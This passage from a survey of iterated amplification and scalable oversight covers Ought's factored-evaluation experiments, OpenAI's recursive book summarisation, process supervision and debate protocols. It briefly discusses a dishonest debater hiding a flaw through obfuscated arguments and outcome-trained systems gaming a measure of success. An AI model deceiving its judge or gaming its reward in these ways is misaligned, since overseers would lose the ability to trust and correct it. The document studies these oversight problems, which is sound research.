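After that, the model made its own training data. For a longer problem, it removed digits one at a time and guessed the full answer after each step. It chose an answer by majority vote among the guesses, then trained to give that answer immediately. The step-by-step method is a form of amplification, and the training is distillation. The model reached 29-digit addition with at least 98% accuracy before accumulated errors stopped its progress.

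Each addition problem leads to just one smaller problem, so errors should build up much more slowly than in the illustration, where the number of base problems doubles at each level.

### Choosing between the fast and slow process

A distilled model can make some mistakes if the system can identify when to check its answers by amplification. In the simplest version of Project 3, a fast process makes one call to the network and a slow process makes at most n calls to the same network. The system always runs the fast process first, then decides whether the slow one is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the extra time, given a time penalty specified with the problem.

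Evans and colleagues suggested two ways to decide when to fall back on the slow process. One is to run both processes on every training problem and train a policy to learn where the slow one helps. This resembles a method that Alex Graves proposed in 2016, in which a network learns when to stop computing. The other is to run the slow process whenever the model's confidence is low. This depends on calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

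Suppose the fast process answers 80 of 100 problems correctly. The system flags 30 answers as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 errors. The slow process then retries those 30 problems, using 10 calls for each, and solves 27.

| | Problems | Correct | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast process, all problems | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Fast answers kept | 70 | 68 | no extra calls |
| Slow process, flagged problems | 30 | 27 | 300 |
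| Combined result | 100 | 95 | 400 |

Running the slow process on everything would take 1,000 calls. Using fewer calls works well only if the system flags the right problems. If it chose 30 at random, they would contain about 6 errors, and even a perfect slow process would raise the number of correct answers only to 86.

Flags are useful only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and good calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. In this example, a model that was 80% confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help find the errors.

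It also has to work on unfamiliar problems, where distillation is most likely to fail. Evans and colleagues cite Chuan Guo and colleagues, who found that image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated by default but that a simple rescaling of their outputs largely fixed this. But a rescaling that works on familiar inputs may not work on new ones.

Agreement between models is another possible signal. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On 5-by-6-digit multiplication, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the kept answers were correct. With this filter and another that removed unusually short answers, the models progressed from 5-digit to 9-digit multiplication with almost no errors. A faster schedule took them to 10 digits, but that run relied on correct answers from outside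 because the researchers used test accuracy to choose which problems came next.

Lee and colleagues discarded the answers the models disagreed on. Project 3 would instead send those problems to the slow process. But checking for agreement doesn't reveal a mistake that most of the models share, and it requires training several models.

The same signal could save computation during training. If the distilled model already answers some class of problems perfectly, the system could skip amplification for that class and spend those calls on problems where the model has more to learn.

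Evans and colleagues weren't sure that IDA needed adaptive computation. They noted that AlphaZero used a fixed share of its remaining time on each move, however difficult the position. They also cited Daniel Fojo and colleagues, who reported that networks taking a fixed number of steps did about as well as networks using Graves's method. An adaptive system would therefore have to beat both a fixed amount of computation and simple rules, such as using more computation on longer problems.

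The later experiments on multiplication and addition don't answer this question, because neither had the model determine which problems needed more work. Deng and colleagues could trade accuracy for speed, but only by removing the same number of steps from every problem. Zhang and Parkes used the slow method to create training data for every new length.

### Whether training reasoning models counts as IDA

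Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, and developers typically train them with reinforcement learning. This process clearly resembles IDA, because extra computation lets the model solve problems it couldn't answer immediately, and training on the results lets it tackle harder ones.

The usual training takes its reward from an outside score, which IDA does not have. For example, Meta trained Code World Model's reasoning on programming and mathematics tasks that a computer can check, so its training is closer to expert iteration than to IDA.

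Reasoning models can also write one long chain of reasoning in which every step has access to the earlier ones, so they don't have to split a problem into parts that separate calls can answer. Reinforcement learning usually improves this reasoning without removing it, while distillation trains the model to answer without it.

So training a reasoning model is not generally IDA. Zhang and Parkes's addition experiment is much closer, because their model used slow reasoning to produce answers, learned to give those answers directly, and had no outside check on them after the first six digits.

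## Supervising work that people cannot check whole: Ought's participants and OpenAI's book summaries

Amplification can improve a model's answers by letting it work through a problem in parts. It can also provide supervision. If a person with help can judge work they couldn't judge alone, their judgments can train a more capable model. Alignment researchers cared about IDA mainly as a source of supervision, but the three projects barely tested this use. In school mathematics and program traces, a computer can mark every answer. Comparing amplified answers with the key measures their accuracy, but doesn't show whether a person without the key could have known which ones to trust.

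Testing supervision requires a judge who can't check the work alone and someone else who knows whether the judge got it right. Ought and OpenAI both met these requirements by using long texts. The judge saw only pieces of a text, and people who had read all of it could assess the result.

### From splitting the work to splitting the judging

Until early 2019, Ought's participants did factored generation, in which they split up a task, handed out the parts and combined the results. A task might be to list all the nouns in a sentence. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, which splits up the judging of an answer instead. A participant would then decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns.

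Ought gave four reasons for moving to factored evaluation. First, where experts or ordinary trained models can already produce good answers, their ability doesn't need to be rebuilt from small pieces as long as someone can judge the results. Second, judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Third, any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subtasks. Fourth, Ought could have made the tree manageable by having experts stand in for whole branches and adversaries choose which branches to expand, but that was already close to factored evaluation.

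The fourth reason was that factored evaluation supplies a reward for training a model. Factored generation produces examples for the model to imitate, but when it can't imitate them exactly, training also needs a reward that ranks its deviations by how bad they are. Christiano and colleagues had expected to need such a reward in many important applications.

The Sudoku comparison is a little generous, because anyone can check a finished grid against fixed rules, while Ought wanted to judge answers to open-ended questions, and there are no such rules for judging those.

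### A judge who can't read the review

In Ought's first version of factored evaluation, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts with access to all of it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quote came from.

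Each question started another round of the game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge, who could also ask questions, had to decide which answer was honest. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking any.

Ought had not shown that this worked reliably when it described the experiment in 2019. It had hoped that players trying to win would discover good ways of questioning, but many of their strategies suited only Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Christiano and Saunders suggested a more general strategy, in which players would always ask the experts how to choose between the two answers and then follow that procedure. Ought saw promise in this and several other strategies but thought none was enough on its own. Participants also misread questions and texts, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

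Splitting the judging didn't keep the trees small either. If every judge asked all six questions, there would be 6 questions in the first round, 36 in the second and 216 in the third. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments for 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the judge at the top still had not chosen an answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single branch and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This saves a lot of work, but only if the branch they pick settles the question.

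### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought reported a simpler experiment, without live questioning. The three people who wrote the 2019 document had all worked on it. It involved no machine learning. Evans (2020) explained in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the goal was to learn how viable IDA is, along with related approaches such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

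An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and supporting quotes. Another expert added quotes to rebut the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true.

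At least four people judged each step. Ought took a percentile of their estimates, such as the 25th, and passed the step if it exceeded a threshold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments. The table gives the results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that at least 80% of accepted claims were true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
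|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, getting 20 of 51 claims right when they had to guess true or false. Judges who saw arguments with one or two levels of evidence did better, but Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy for the two-level arguments fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

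The first two rows show that quotes help, which is not surprising. Only the last row splits an argument among several judges, so the effect of splitting has to be judged by comparing it with the row above, and Ought's results don't show whether the two really differ. The judges of main claims in the last row could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for the judges in the row above.

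Some errors came from showing each judge so little. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Details throughout the review made this clear, including that one character had finished college, but they were hard to fit into a rebuttal quote of 200 characters. Ought described the pattern in terms of a claim S, a quote q and the full text t:

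P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Even a judge who reasons perfectly from the quote will think the claim is probably true, so more careful judges wouldn't solve the problem. Ought proposed larger trees, and rebuttals that could contain their own claims.

It also hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. The researcher Wei Dai later asked under Evans's post whether this was the final update, since he could find nothing more recent, but nobody replied there.

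### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI tried decomposition as a source of supervision for a large model. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. Christiano was one of the team's two managers. The system summarized a book in four stages:

1. A fixed program cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or word fragments. An average book had about 200 passages.
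2. The model summarized each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages in view.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result.
4. The system repeated the joining and summarizing until one summary remained, usually after three levels.

To train the model, paid labelers first wrote summaries for it to imitate. They then compared pairs of its summaries, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Those predictions supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. A single model wrote the summaries at every level, because summarizing summaries is much like summarizing the original text.

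A labeler judging an upper-level summary read only the lower-level summaries that went into it, which made supervision much faster. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average and summarizing it took over an hour more, which together was more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7, and about 15% scored 5. A score of 6 is similar to that of the average human-written summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

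Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge each summary against its immediate input, even if that input misrepresented the book, so the labelers did not fully supervise the summary of the whole book. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeler one level up would have rewarded a summary that faithfully repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text, with the lower-level summaries as an aid, but the models couldn't take in enough text at once.

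Like Ought's judges, their system had trouble with evidence spread thinly across a text. Signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even when together they form a main theme of the book.

### What training on the whole tree added

Wu and colleagues first trained on the opening section of each book, which consisted of 10 to 13 passages and one summary that combined them. They then trained on tasks from the whole tree. The extra training did not clearly help, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

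The researchers could not explain the drop, and didn't rule out a bug or chance differences between training runs. The lack of improvement may be partly because the inputs got worse higher up the tree. Labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so their comparisons gave the model a noisier signal.

The upper levels matter most for the question of supervision, because labelers at those levels were judging summaries of text they hadn't read. Training at those levels added nothing. This could be good news, if a model that has learned to combine summaries at one level can do it at any level. But it could also mean that people's judgments at the upper levels were too noisy to help. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

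Training a model on its own summaries creates a further difficulty. The model learns to combine summaries written by an earlier version of itself, but training changes how it writes. When it next summarizes a book from the bottom up, the summaries reaching the second level differ from the ones it practiced on. The second level's output changes too, and the mismatch grows toward the top. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. They dealt with it by training on the lower levels first, and found that more training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up. Möhn's experiments, by contrast, deliberately added errors to the overseer's work.

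Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, except that it uses a fixed decomposition and starts training from the lowest tasks instead of using the whole tree. They also left out distillation. A model that summarized a book in one call would have needed a much larger context window, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation went into the individual passages.

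The model therefore never learned to break a task down, and people didn't have to work out how to do it either. Still, the experiment shows that labelers can train a model on a long task by judging small parts of it, at least when a program can split the task.

### What experiments with people can show

An experiment that Ought's team helped with in autumn 2018 shows how hard such results are to interpret. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing on their notes and code. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Forty-one people worked on one problem without solving it, probably because of a one-line bug. But the volunteers worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and a single programmer might have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Many of the attempts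 may have failed only for lack of time.

Skeptics of decomposition think such failures were predictable from ordinary working life. A lawyer and a business owner usually write a worse contract together than one person who understands both the law and the business. Engineers on a team have to keep explaining their work to each other, because the best fix for one component may be to change another. Skeptics accept that factories and markets split some problems well, but a general method of alignment would have to split every subproblem it met, and it could fail if even a few could not be split.

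Others object that neither companies nor short experiments reveal much about hard problems. If each question leads to two more, a hundred rounds of IDA would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. A few dozen people can't show what such a tree could do. Copies of one model can also share an elaborate procedure that an organization would have to teach to each employee. Skeptics answer that organizations tend to work worse as they grow, so anyone who expects enormous trees to work better needs to explain why.

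Defenders add that Ought never meant its tests to refute decomposition. They say Ought chose very hard tasks because success would have supported a case for safety, while failure would have left open whether a larger tree or a better strategy could succeed. That may be right, but it means the experiments could provide evidence for decomposition and hardly any against it, and the experiments didn't produce a clear success.

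Ought acknowledged in August 2022 that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. After a failure, Ought found it hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have been a better test.

### From experiments to process supervision

By then Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Having users made it easier to decide which tasks to study. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains the principle behind Elicit. A process-based system works through steps that people can understand and supervise directly, while an outcome-based system learns as a whole from its final results.

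Ought (2022) illustrated the difference with an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could reward it for decisions that later prove profitable, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has AI tools to help evaluate them. The second approach is still possible for long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where results may come too late to train on. It also gives the system less reason to game a measure of success.

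Elicit might break the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind into separate questions about the participants and the researchers. It might then narrow the question about participants to whether there was a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Ought reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. But a user can open the paper and look for the placebo, so Elicit's popularity is not evidence that people can supervise work they couldn't otherwise check.

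People outside Ought have also taken up the idea of supervising process. A January 2025 update to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* gives it another name, MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

### Debate when nobody can find the flaw

In the kind of debate closest to Ought's game with two experts, AI systems break a disagreement into smaller ones until they reach one that a person can settle. For example, one system might defend a large change to a program while another looks for faults. They could narrow the dispute to which version of a library the program uses, and a judge can check that without understanding the rest.

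A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are extremely hard to check. The honest debater may know that one of the subclaims is false but have no way to tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had appeared in experiments by 2020.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules. A prover splits the problem into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps a dishonest prover.

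Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win too, but only with an argument that is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all hold is not stable. If the estimator lowers each step from certain to 99% likely, the chance that all of them hold falls to about 37%. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. (An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The version from July 2026 corrects this.)

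The proof models human judgment as an oracle that gives a fixed, correct answer to each question. But Ought's judges often disagreed widely about a single step in an argument about a film review.
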